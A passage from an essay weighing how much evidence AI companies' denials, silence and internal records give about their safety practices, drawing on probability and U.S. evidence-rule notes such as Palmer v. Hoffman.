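| OpenAI: the October dismissals weren't about safety concerns | Little | Calmer staff and a better legal position | No; it named no rule or act | No | Partly; the three described possible breaches |
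| Kolter: he hadn't known OpenAI to put profit before safety | Risk of perjury if false | Protecting a company he helps direct | Partly; he cited about 200 safety staff | No | No |
| Anthropic: its safeguards are among the industry's strongest | Nothing | Reassured customers and investors | No | No | Partly; Coxon had seen no compromise on safety |

These statements are no better as evidence than the accusations, and the two least specific ones are worse than most. A flat denial is especially weak evidence. If a company denies 99% of false accusations and 95% of true ones, a denial is only 1.04 times as likely when the accusation is false as when it is true. OpenAI's later concession that its Pentagon deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" is more credible than a denial would have been, because it was embarrassing.

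A company's refusal to answer is also weak evidence. The federal rules sometimes let a court treat silence as agreement, on the theory that a person would deny a false accusation. But the drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition warn, when discussing criminal cases, that someone may stay silent on a lawyer's advice. Companies get the same advice, so we can infer little from OpenAI's failure to answer Kahn's questions about computing power.

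Routine records would be better evidence than denials or silence. The same notes discuss *Palmer v. Hoffman*, a 1943 case in which a railway wanted to use its engineer's report on a crossing accident. The Supreme Court kept the report out because the railway had prepared it for "litigating, not railroading". By the same reasoning, the computing budgets that OpenAI reviewed each quarter, which its managers needed to run the company, would be much better evidence of how it treated Leike's team than anything it said after he resigned.
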